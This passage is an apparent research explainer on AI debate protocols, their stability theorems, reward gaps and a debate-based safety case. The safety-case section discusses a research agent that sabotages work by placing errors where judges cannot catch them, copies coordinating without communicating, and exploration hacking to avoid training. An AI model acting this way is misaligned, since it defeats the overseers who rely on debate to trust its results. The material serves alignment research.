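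Li and colleagues' protocol hardly uses Bob's abilities, although he can solve the same problems as Alice. They suggest that a better protocol might use those abilities to exploit the limits on what she can compute. They also suggest that researchers could drop the assumption that human judgment is a black box.

Complexity theory shows how much it can help to see inside a computation instead of only querying it. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. His method rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial and evaluates it at numbers other than 0 and 1. A false polynomial differs from the right one at nearly every point, so checking a few random points exposes it. But to apply this method to human judgment, the checker would need a person's answers at points that don't correspond to any question.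 A person can say whether a study is flawed, but not what their answer would be if a yes-or-no fact about the study had the value 17. Li and colleagues think such methods probably can't be adapted to human judgment, because that would essentially require reading the code behind it.

Chen and colleagues show what is possible when the oracle does have such structure, in their case because it is a polynomial of low degree. Their prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker compares them with the oracle at one random point. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a prover with any false answers almost certainly fails, even if the conclusion depends on every answer. The checker makes one query instead of ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. A database can be converted into such a polynomial. They see the result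 as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, and perhaps eventually towards ones closer to human judgment.

### How accurate must an honest prover be?

A single loss proves that Alice lied only if she never loses when honest. If she sometimes makes mistakes when honest, a loss is evidence of lying only if she loses less often when honest than when lying. The simple calculation below is not a published theorem.

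If each of her answers is wrong with probability δ, an honest Alice may lose up to about *qd*δ of her debates to a hostile Bob. A liar loses at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> of them, but perhaps no more than that. The rates are therefore certain to differ only if *qd*δ is below ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>, or

δ < 1/(*qd*ρ<sup>*d*</sup>).

For 99 subclaims, three levels and ρ = 4, this gives δ < 1/(297 × 64). Alice must therefore get fewer than about one answer in 19,000 wrong, an error rate of 0.005%. The limit shrinks by a factor of more than four with each added level.

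| Levels | Leaves | Lowest loss rate of a liar | Highest safe prover error (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 0.25% |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 96 million | 1 in 256 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0002% |

An Alice whose error rate is just within the limit would be almost impossible to tell from a liar, so in practice her rate has to be well below it. At three levels and an error rate of 0.001%, she loses up to 0.3% of debates, compared with at least 1.6% for a liar. Running 600 debates about each claim and rejecting it after five losses would wrongly reject fewer than 4% of honest claims and accept fewer than 5% of false ones. This works only if her mistakes vary from run to run, because a hostile Bob can beat her every time with a subclaim she always gets wrong.

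The limit on δ is this strict largely because Bob can look for her mistakes. If he had to choose at random by the prescribed weights, he would look at only one of her 99 answers at each level, and the probability that it was wrong would be at most about δ. Over three levels, she would lose at most about 3δ of debates this way, so the limit on δ would rise a hundredfold, to about 0.5%.

She also needs a margin at the stability check to benefit from this. Suppose the limit is 4. With 66 papers in favour, ρ is 3.9, which is under the limit, so her argument passes. If she misreports one of them as opposed, only 16 of the remaining 65 must be wrong to overturn the vote, so ρ rises to 4.06 and she loses at once. With 80 papers in favour, she could make 14 such mistakes and still pass.

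Bob can follow the prescribed strategy without understanding the subject, because he only has to solve a linear program and draw a random number. An ordinary computer program could take his place, and the published guarantee against liars would still hold even though the debate would no longer have a second debater. A capable Bob can do better than the guarantee because he may see where Alice is lying, but he can then also see where an honest Alice has made a mistake.

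### Checking answers without a second debater

The single-prover method of Chen and colleagues relies on a related condition called robustness. A computation is robust to a fraction *r* of errors if changing up to that fraction of the human answers never changes its result. Questions can depend on earlier answers, so if an early answer changes, the later questions are recalculated, and only directly altered answers count as errors.

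In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover runs the whole computation and records every question and the answer a human would give. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so the checker would notice any later change. It then uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result, without the checker having to read the record. The checker then picks 2/*r* entries at random and asks people those questions.

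If more than a fraction *r* of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most

(1 − *r*)<sup>2/*r*</sup> ≤ *e*<sup>−2</sup>,

or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is right anyway. For a computation that tolerates errors in 10% of its answers, 20 questions are enough, however long the computation is.

This protocol protects only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against any prover, but it needs more human answers, roughly in proportion to the number of stages at which new questions depend on earlier answers.

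Robustness implies stability. If a conclusion stays the same despite errors in a fraction *r* of its answers, every sensitive block contains more than that fraction of the answers. Equal weights on all the answers, adding up to 1/*r*, therefore cover every block, so ρ is at most 1/*r*. Li and colleagues use this argument to describe robustness as a special case of their condition for a single split, in which the checker inspects all answers equally.

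Unequal weights can make a large difference. Suppose a claim requires support from one key study and from a majority of 97 other papers, 65 of which support it. A single error in the key study can overturn the conclusion, so errors in fewer than 2% of the answers can be enough to make the claim fail. Checking answers at random would mean checking nearly all of them. But the dual program gives the key study a weight of 1 and each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 4.8. Bob then checks the key study about a fifth of the time, and a false claim survives one level with probability at most 79%.

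Neither method covers everything the other does. Chen and colleagues' method requires the full computation to be fixed at the start, and the honest prover has to carry out all of it. For the three-level tree of 99-way votes, the prover would have to record about 970,000 answers. In a debate, Alice gives 297 answers and can build the tree as she goes, although finding those answers may take her a long time.

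With a complete record, a checker could allow an honest but imperfect prover a few wrong answers in the sample, since the conclusion can survive them. Suppose a computation tolerates errors in 10% of its answers and an honest prover gets 1% wrong at random. A checker who samples 100 answers and rejects the record if five or more are wrong would reject this prover less than 1% of the time. If more than 10% of the record's answers were wrong, the checker would accept it less than 3% of the time.

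The three-level tree of votes tolerates fewer errors, because 4,913 wrong leaves, or 0.5% of the total, can overturn it. But a checker who sampled 2,500 leaves and rejected the record if seven or more were wrong could accept a prover with an error rate of 0.1% and still catch more than 95% of liars. That error rate is about 20 times what a hostile Bob would allow in the recursive debate. This higher tolerance depends on the prover's mistakes being scattered, since a few thousand badly placed ones would make the conclusion wrong.

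Some computations are beyond any such method. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that no single-prover system can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer and the answers follow no pattern, the checker has to verify them all.

Chen and colleagues leave open how many realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols. They also point out that their checker knows exactly which computation the prover should carry out, and only lacks the time to do it. People supervising an AI system on a task that nobody knows how to do have no exact description of the computation, and Chen and colleagues ask whether any protocol could work without one.

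## How close to perfect play must training come?

No training process produces perfect debaters. Developers stop when the debaters' rewards have nearly stopped improving, so they need to know how honest the debaters will be at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about this for prover-estimator debate. In this protocol, Bob gives each subclaim a probability and Alice has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim.

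At the start, Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw, which neither debater controls, then comes out yes with Bob's probability. If it matches Alice's answer, she earns a small reward of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where ρ is the limit on the argument's sensitivity and *d* is the depth. The debate then repeats these steps at each level:

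1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
3. A random draw picks one combination, and the agreed function turns it into a yes (1) or no (0) for the claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for the level. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed. Bob loses whatever she earns.
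5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on Bob's overall probability for it.

The stake is 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> at the top and grows by a factor of ρ with each level down, reaching 1 at the bottom, where the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

### One false estimate, three levels down

Suppose a claim is true if most of 13 experiments support it, and eight do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the vote, so ρ is 8/2 = 4. Whether an experiment supports the claim depends on a similar vote one level down, and the tree has three levels. Alice correctly answers yes. Bob, who wants her to lose, says 20%, which is 80 percentage points too low.

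Alice says "too low" and lists the 13 experiments. If Bob now admits that the eight are sound, the draw favours the claim and Alice earns 0.8 × 1/64 = 0.0125. To avoid this, he needs probabilities for the experiments that also make the claim 20% likely. He loses least by coordinating his doubts: he says there is an 80% chance that two of the eight are wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 20%, so Bob has replaced one error of 80 points with eight errors of 20 points.

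Alice picks one of the eight and says that 80% is too low. Bob can hide this error in the same way, with estimates of 95% one level down and 98.75% at the leaves, where the judge says yes and Bob can't hide the error any longer.

| Claim in dispute | Bob's estimate | Error | Stake | Alice's expected reward if Bob stops lying here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 20% | 80 points | 1/64 | 0.0125 |
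| One level down | 80% | 20 points | 1/16 | 0.0125 |
| Two levels down | 95% | 5 points | 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| Leaf | 98.75% | 1.25 points | 1 | 0.0125 |

Bob loses the same amount wherever he stops, because the stakes grow as fast as his error can shrink. He can also exaggerate and give probabilities that make the claim impossible. Alice then loses a little at that level, but his larger errors about the experiments let her win back at least as much at lower levels.

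This argument works for any depth. Let *e*<sub>*k*</sub> be Bob's error about the disputed claim when *k* levels remain. If Alice always picks the subclaim he has misjudged most, stability limits the error that his new probabilities imply for the claim to ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. Her expected reward at that level is therefore at least

(*e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)/ρ<sup>*k*</sup> = *e*<sub>*k*</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*</sup> − *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*−1</sup>.

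When we add up the levels and the judge's final verdict, every term cancels except *e*<sub>*d*</sub>/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. The draw at the start adds (1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average. In the example, she would earn 1/256, or 0.0039, if Bob told the truth throughout, but his lie raises this to 0.0133.

### Why lies earn almost nothing

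Suppose Alice's claim depends on four subclaims all being true, but one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 75%. If Alice calls one of the 75% estimates too low, she gains 25 points in three cases out of four and loses 75 points in the fourth, so on average she gains nothing. To gain from the lie, she would have to know something about the subclaims that Bob's estimates leave out.

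Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by using Alice's strategy to construct Bob. They start with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. They look for a test, computed with Alice's strategy, that can distinguish his probabilities from the truth on average. Whenever they find one, they adjust his probabilities to defeat it and look for another. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of making many small corrections, limits the number of corrections needed. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

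Their first main theorem, Theorem 6.1, has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer all its subclaims correctly, she can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small slack ν. A circuit of size O(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/ν<sup>2</sup>) can compute his strategy, if each gate may consult Alice.

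The slack must be much smaller than the honest reward, or a liar might earn as much as an honest prover. With ρ = 4, each extra level reduces the honest reward by a factor of four, so the upper bound on Bob's size grows by a factor of at least 16, in addition to its steep growth with width. A trained Bob might be far smaller than this bound, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

### What the first version got wrong

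In the first version of the protocol, from 2025, Bob gave a probability for each subclaim in turn, conditional on the outcomes drawn for the earlier subclaims. If Alice chose a subclaim, the debate continued with its conditional probability.

In the example with four subclaims, Bob thinks that exactly one is false. If the draw makes the first three true, his conditional probability for the fourth is zero. Alice can then choose the fourth subclaim and call zero too low, and she is right three times out of four. She earns a large reward even though Bob's view was reasonable. In the corrected protocol, his overall probability for the fourth subclaim is 75% however the draw comes out, so this trick doesn't work.

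The old definition of stability had a related weakness, because it considered only errors that stayed small after every possible sequence of earlier answers. This excludes most coordinated errors. If Bob's probability for each of the eight supporting experiments is off by at most 1% after every such sequence, the vote fails at most 0.27% of the time. If the errors can be coordinated, the vote can fail 4% of the time even though each experiment is wrong only 1% of the time. The first version used ρ = ½, which means that errors shrink on the way up the tree, and under the old definition the vote meets that condition for errors of 1%. The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's overall chance of error. Under it, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, and it is 4 for this vote.

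The correction weakened the guarantee. The first version guaranteed an honest Alice an average reward of nearly 1/*n* on questions of length *n*, even if the full argument had *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. For the halved computation, ρ is 2 and the corrected reward is about one divided by twice the number of steps.

### How small must the remaining gains be?

In an approximate equilibrium, neither debater can gain more than a small amount α by changing strategy. Theorem 6.2 describes how accurate Alice is in such a state. It uses a tolerance that the paper calls ε, but which is written θ here because ε already stands for critic error. If

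α < θ/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>,

Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5θ of the questions correctly. The theorem also requires that she could have given a stable argument, with correct answers throughout, on all but a similarly tiny fraction of them.

The factor of 5 is roughly the sum of the allowances in the proof. Alice's and Bob's strategies may each be α short of the best, which accounts for 2θ. The slack in Bob's estimates adds another θ. The last 2θ covers questions on which an honest Alice has no stable argument or doesn't know all the answers.

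With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and θ = 0.02, Alice is right on more than 90% of questions if α is below 0.02/256, or about 0.00008. The final verdict alone can be worth up to 1, so this condition requires that neither debater could gain even 0.01% of that by switching strategies. With ten levels, the limit falls to 0.02/4,194,304, or about five billionths.

| Levels | Honest reward, ρ = 2 | Largest α, ρ = 2 | Honest reward, ρ = 4 | Largest α, ρ = 4 |
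|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 1/256 | 7.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 5 | 1/64 | 3.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1/4,096 | 4.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 9.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1/4.2 million | 4.8 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 20 | 1/2.1 million | 9.5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 1/4.4 trillion | 4.5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

A better proof couldn't relax these limits much. In the three-level debate, an Alice who lies on a tenth of the questions against an accurate Bob earns only a tenth of 1/256, or about 0.0004, less than an honest one. An α of 0.0004 therefore already allows her to be wrong 10% of the time, and the theorem's limit is only five times stricter. At an α of 0.004, she could lie on every question and still be in an approximate equilibrium. The rewards then wouldn't be what made Alice honest, though training might still produce an honest Alice for another reason, such as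 the model being honest to begin with.

### Why a small reward gap makes training hard

The reward gap is the difference in expected reward between honest and dishonest play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at about 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and estimate that training needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to get a useful signal. For the three levels of votes, this is 64 debates. If Bob picked experiments at random in an ordinary recursive debate, he might need 13<sup>3</sup>, or about 2,200, debates to catch one flaw. At ten levels, even the stable argument needs about a million debates for each useful signal.

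Noise can raise these numbers considerably. In a simple model, the judge says yes to 95% of the leaves on which debates end, and Bob correctly gives each a 95% chance of a yes. Alice's final reward then has a standard deviation of 0.22, about 56 times the honest reward of 1/256. Reducing the uncertainty to half the honest reward requires averaging over 12,000 debates, or more than three trillion with ten levels. Checking that a rival strategy gains no more than the permitted α is harder, and takes about 31 million debates even with three levels.

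Alice can also earn more from Bob's small mistakes than from honesty. Suppose the judge says yes to 95.4% of those leaves and Bob keeps saying 95%. If Alice notices, she earns 0.004 per debate by calling his estimates too low, which is as much as she earns for honesty in a three-level debate. With ten levels, an error of 0.00002 percentage points is enough to match the reward for honesty. Training would then mostly reward Alice for predicting small quirks of the judge.

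Raising the reward for the original answer doesn't solve this. Alice earns that reward when the draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her, so a larger reward gives Bob more reason to misstate his estimate when she is right. The stakes deeper in the debate have to be large enough that he loses more than he gains by misstating it. Multiplying them all by the same number would raise them, but it would also magnify the noise.

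### Does it matter who moves first?

Theorem 6.2 is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy and Bob, the follower, chooses the best reply to it. An honest Alice can use the same strategy against every Bob. But the strategy Bob uses to keep a dishonest Alice's reward low is built from hers, so he may need different probabilities if she changes how she lies.

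In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning each side has one honest strategy that works whatever the other does. Bob follows fixed rules, so he doesn't have to learn anything about Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas Theorem 6.2 only limits the average number of wrong answers. Under Theorem 6.2, an Alice who is right 90% of the time could be wrong about every question on one subject.

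Li and colleagues say that training for dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" in practice, but their paper contains no training experiments. The theoretical advantage is easier to measure. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and neither debater can gain more than α by changing strategy. Alice could always win by being honest, so she must win at least 1 − α of her debates. If she lies on a fraction *g* of questions, the prescribed Bob would limit her win rate to 1 − *g*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and the actual Bob does at most α worse. So *g* is at most 2αρ<sup>*d*</sup>. For ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, α must be below about 0.0008 to keep lies under 10%, which is ten times the limit for prover-estimator debate.

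This simple calculation assumes that an honest Alice can answer every question. Its limit also shrinks by a factor of ρ per level. A dominant strategy means Bob doesn't have to adapt, but it doesn't widen the reward gap.

Developers of prover-estimator debate have to keep Bob's training ahead of Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has roughly learned his best reply before she changes again. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on a version of the protocol with five updates to Bob for each one to Alice, but the models didn't settle into honest play.

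### What to do about the errors that remain

Even if training meets the conditions of Theorem 6.2, Alice may be wrong on up to a fraction 5θ of questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could argue that a system with such an error rate is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

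The argument has four claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. The second is that in any such equilibrium, the agent's error rate doesn't exceed a certain limit. The third is that continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit. The fourth is that an agent with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues restrict what the agent can do. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A separately trained copy of the model debates the paper's accuracy several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

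These measures are supposed to create a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage. Let *u* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions before the next retraining, *T* the total number of decisions and ε′ the error rate left after training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss would then be on the order of

*uk*√*T* + *u*ε′*T*.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second is the loss from errors that training never removes. If *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%, and we ignore constant factors, the second term overtakes the first after a million decisions. From then on, retraining more often helps less than lowering ε′. In a three-level debate with ρ = 4, lowering the guaranteed error rate from 10% to 1% requires an α of 0.000008, a tenth of the previous limit.

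### Errors by chance and errors by design

An error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1% of them are bad, it makes ten errors. A convincing false result might require errors in five particular places, such as the choice of data and the test that would have exposed the false result. If each action is bad by chance, independently of the others, all five are bad in about one run in ten billion. An agent that chooses where to make its ten errors can make those five in every run.

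Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the agent as if it deliberately used every remaining error to do as much harm as possible, in exactly the cases that the judge can't catch. The question is then whether it can commit *Z* bad actions in one run, where *Z* is the smallest number that could cause an unacceptable outcome. In the example, a *Z* of 5 would be far too low. If *Z* were 25 and each action had an independent 1% chance of being bad, about one run in 24,000 would contain enough bad actions.

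But this calculation again assumes that the number of errors is random. A limit on the average error rate still allows an agent to behave perfectly in 90 runs and take 100 bad actions in each of ten others. Retraining can discourage this only if the debates detect some of those actions, and only after the first few have happened. The resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Repeating the debate about a paper doesn't help either if the paper exploits a blind spot that all the debates share.

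The judge's errors matter in the same way during training. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out, because such errors reward honest and dishonest answers equally often. When the reward gap is small, though, this takes a very large number of debates. Systematic errors don't average out.

Treating every error as sabotage may be too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about serious matters, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. They also suggest that a system with a proven low error rate is probably not badly misaligned. However, the theorem alone doesn't support either suggestion, since it counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally.

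### How would anyone know that training had got there?

The first claim in the safety case may be the hardest to support. If rewards stop rising, that shows only that training has found no better strategy nearby. A model might also avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to know about.

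Buhl and colleagues propose several tests. One is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward then drops significantly, Bob had not yet found his best reply. For a three-level debate with ρ = 4 and θ = 0.02, even a drop of 0.00008 is significant, so the test must be able to detect changes that small to confirm the theorem's condition. Even if the test finds no drop, Bob may still have a better reply, since his extra training might have missed the same strategies as before.

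There is also little theory about whether ordinary training can reach the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Efficient algorithms exist for games whose strategies can all be listed in a table, but a debate between language models has far too many strategies for that. Buhl and colleagues suspect that the training time for debate may have "bad constants or exponents", partly because a model may have to turn intuitive knowledge into very large trees of explicit argument. They conclude that current techniques don't yet make the overall argument strong.

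## Can extra evidence and cross-checks inside one argument catch mistakes?

Debaters may still make mistakes after training, so it would help if their arguments could survive a few. One way to achieve this is to support each judgment in an argument with several pieces of evidence. In the software review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect Alice to supply many tests of her code. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but if they all pass, the code probably works.

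### The theorem about independent evidence

The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, turned this idea into a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that *s* independent pieces of evidence support each human judgment in a computation, and that the majority of them decides it. Each piece had to be almost always right, whatever the other pieces showed. Their Theorem 8.3 says that such a computation has a stable argument if

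*s* = Ω(*c*<sup>*d*</sup>),

which means that *s* must grow at least in proportion to *c*<sup>*d*</sup>. Here *d* is the depth, and the full argument for a question of length *n* has about *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps.

The proof rebuilds the computation so that ordinary steps alternate with majority votes. Each input to an ordinary step becomes the majority verdict of κ copies of the computation below it, where κ is more than three. Every copy needs fresh evidence, so each level of voting multiplies the evidence needed per judgment by κ, and *d* levels need κ<sup>*d*</sup> pieces. With κ = 5, each judgment needs 125 pieces in a three-level argument and almost ten million in a ten-level one. This growth is polynomial in *n* if the depth is logarithmic in *n*, but few real judgments have ten million independent pieces of evidence behind them.

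Majority votes work very well when the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 judgments to be right, each decided by a majority vote of five pieces of evidence, and each piece is independently wrong 1.5% of the time. Each vote is then wrong about 0.003% of the time, and the conclusion is wrong at most 0.33% of the time. If each judgment rested on a single piece of evidence instead, at least one of the 100 would be wrong 78% of the time.

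### Does the theorem survive the correction?

The corrected paper of July 2026 omits Theorem 8.3, along with its definitions and proof, and doesn't replace them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report an error in the definition of stability behind their main theorem, and Theorem 8.3 only showed that arguments were stable under that definition. The theorem may still hold under the old definition, but the corrected guarantees don't use it. Brown-Cohen and Irving's claim that enough independent evidence always yields a stable argument therefore has no published proof for the corrected protocol. The later protocol of Li and colleagues also has no construction for turning independent evidence into a stable argument, although AISI's research agenda still refers to the original condition, under the name *s*-supportedness.

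The old construction doesn't carry over to the corrected definition, which allows an opponent to coordinate errors. A simple calculation, not a published result, shows why. If a conclusion needs 100 judgments and each rests on one piece of evidence, ρ is 100. If each judgment instead rests on five pieces, the opponent can pick one judgment at random and corrupt three of its five pieces. Each piece is then wrong only 0.6% of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ rises to 167. With still more evidence per judgment, ρ approaches 200.

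Five times as much evidence therefore makes this argument less stable. A vote lowers ρ when it replaces a requirement that every subclaim hold, as in the example with 99 papers. Adding votes underneath such a requirement protects against independent errors but not coordinated ones.

### How much is dependent evidence worth?

Alice may write 100 tests for her code, but if she has misunderstood what the code should do, all 100 can test for the wrong behaviour. Even much weaker connections between pieces of evidence limit what a large number of them can achieve. If the errors of any two pieces have correlation *r*, then *n* pieces are worth only

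*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula compares variances. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, but with correlated errors the result is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times larger.

| Pieces of evidence | Worth at *r* = 0.01 | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 20 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
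| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

However much evidence Alice adds, it's never worth more than 1/*r* independent pieces. A correlation of 0.01 caps it at 100.

For a majority vote, even this is too optimistic. If 100 independent pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is practically never wrong. But suppose one argument in 900 has a hidden flaw that makes every piece wrong, and in all other arguments the pieces err independently 9.9% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two pieces' errors is only 0.01. The majority is now wrong in at least one argument in 900, however many pieces vote.

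A 2026 forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, applies this idea to Theorem 8.3. In its example, the evidence for a judgment is either all right or, because of a shared blind spot, all wrong. The majority is then wrong exactly as often as a single piece of evidence, however many pieces are counted. In the example with 100 judgments, if each judgment has its own blind spot that causes an error 1.5% of the time, the conclusion is wrong 78% of the time, the same as without voting.

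The note also warns that one blind spot could affect many judgments across the tree, especially if one model produced all the evidence. This would weaken an argument that relies on different branches to correct each other. But when all 100 judgments have to be right, shared errors make failure less frequent. A single blind spot behind all of them would spoil the conclusion 1.5% of the time, compared with 78% if the errors were independent.

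If a judge knows only how often each piece of evidence is wrong and how strongly the errors are correlated, Cantelli's inequality limits how often a majority vote over many pieces can be wrong. For an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 0.56%, or about one argument in 180. The worst case is a flaw that corrupts just over half the evidence. That is enough to flip the vote, and the same correlation allows such a flaw to occur more often than the all-or-nothing blind spot that the note gives as the worst case.

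### Why checking one item at a time doesn't help

Suppose the judge checks one piece of evidence from each of many arguments and finds that 10% are wrong. Independent errors and a flaw shared by the evidence within an argument would explain this equally well. They differ only in how often pieces from the same argument are wrong together, so the judge has to check at least two pieces from the same argument to distinguish them.

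Weak correlations are hard to detect. A correlation measured from *N* pairs has a standard error of about 1/√*N*, so it takes about 40,000 pairs from different arguments before a correlation of 0.01 is two standard errors above zero. Checking every piece in an argument is more informative, but the judge would still have to check about 2,700 whole arguments for a 95% chance of seeing at least once a flaw that affects one argument in 900.

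The forum note suggests using records of past debates to estimate the correlation, and refusing to trust a vote when the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is too high. This could work when the dependence is accidental, but a dishonest Alice chooses which pieces to connect and could supply independent evidence until she had built up a good record.

Dependence does less harm if Bob can see it. If five studies openly use the same data set, he can challenge the data set, and one check deals with all five. Evidence that looks independent but may not be is harder to handle, and according to the first version of the prover-estimator paper, questions to the human oracle can't determine whether it is independent. AISI lists this as an open problem. It expects the right test to depend on the field, and perhaps on whether the evidence comes from experiments or from abstract argument. It also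 asks on which topics the independence assumption is realistic, and whether a weaker form of independence would be enough for a proof. A separate debate about independence might not resolve the question, because its evidence could have hidden connections too.

### Asking a copy that doesn't know the branch

Debaters use cross-examination to look for contradictions rather than to add evidence. Barnes and colleagues introduced it because dishonest debaters kept changing what they meant. In one of their physics debates, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and its air bubble. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase.

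Without cross-examination, Alice can wait to see what Bob challenges. She can then say she meant the ice alone if he disputes the increase, or the whole iceberg if he disputes the spill. Bob can try to explain this trick to the judge, but that is hard in a short message and didn't reliably work in practice.

Under the new rules, Bob can question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim. The copy hasn't seen anything that happened later, so it can't fit its answer to the branch he has chosen. If the copies consistently say "the ice alone", Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently include the air, he attacks the increase. If they disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers Bob quotes.

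The same method also makes the halved computation work when the memory is too large for the judge to read. Bob asks fresh copies of Alice for single bits of the memory at particular steps. If they answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to the program's whole history before the debate begins, and Bob can trace the fault as before. By the end of the debate, only a few bits matter, and Alice must either defend a step that breaks the program's rule or contradict her copies about one of those bits. With perfect players, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long.

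Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate includes a small version of cross-examination. In the last round, Alice has to supply the relevant part of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate. Suppose she falsely claims that a school can schedule all its classes without needing any teacher in two rooms at once. If she knew which clash Bob was worried about, she could invent a timetable that avoided it. Because she can't see the debate, her answers all have to come from one timetable, which must contain a clash somewhere.

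### Which mistakes does cross-examination catch?

The chance of exposing a contradiction depends on how much the copies' answers vary. The rules of Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask copies of the opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If each copy of a dishonest Alice picks one of two meanings at random, ten answers will include both meanings 99.8% of the time.

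Careless slips show up in the same way, which is a problem for an honest Alice. If she misspeaks in 5% of her answers, a dishonest Bob has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer in ten, and he can choose to show the judge only that one. Even if she misspeaks in only 1%, his chance is almost 10%. It would be much safer to ask nine copies and take the majority answer. By a simple calculation, with a slip rate of 5%, the majority would be wrong only about 0.003% of the time if the slips were independent. The judge could still treat an even split as a sign of evasion.

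A commenter on the writeup pointed out that Bob might also ask something so obscure that honest copies disagree about it. Another commenter found a weakness in a version for teams of two people, which Barnes and colleagues had not tested. In that version, a debater who suspects the opponent of changing an answer can have the opponent's partner answer the same question without the later context. The challenger's own partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. But a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge even if the opponent has done nothing wrong.

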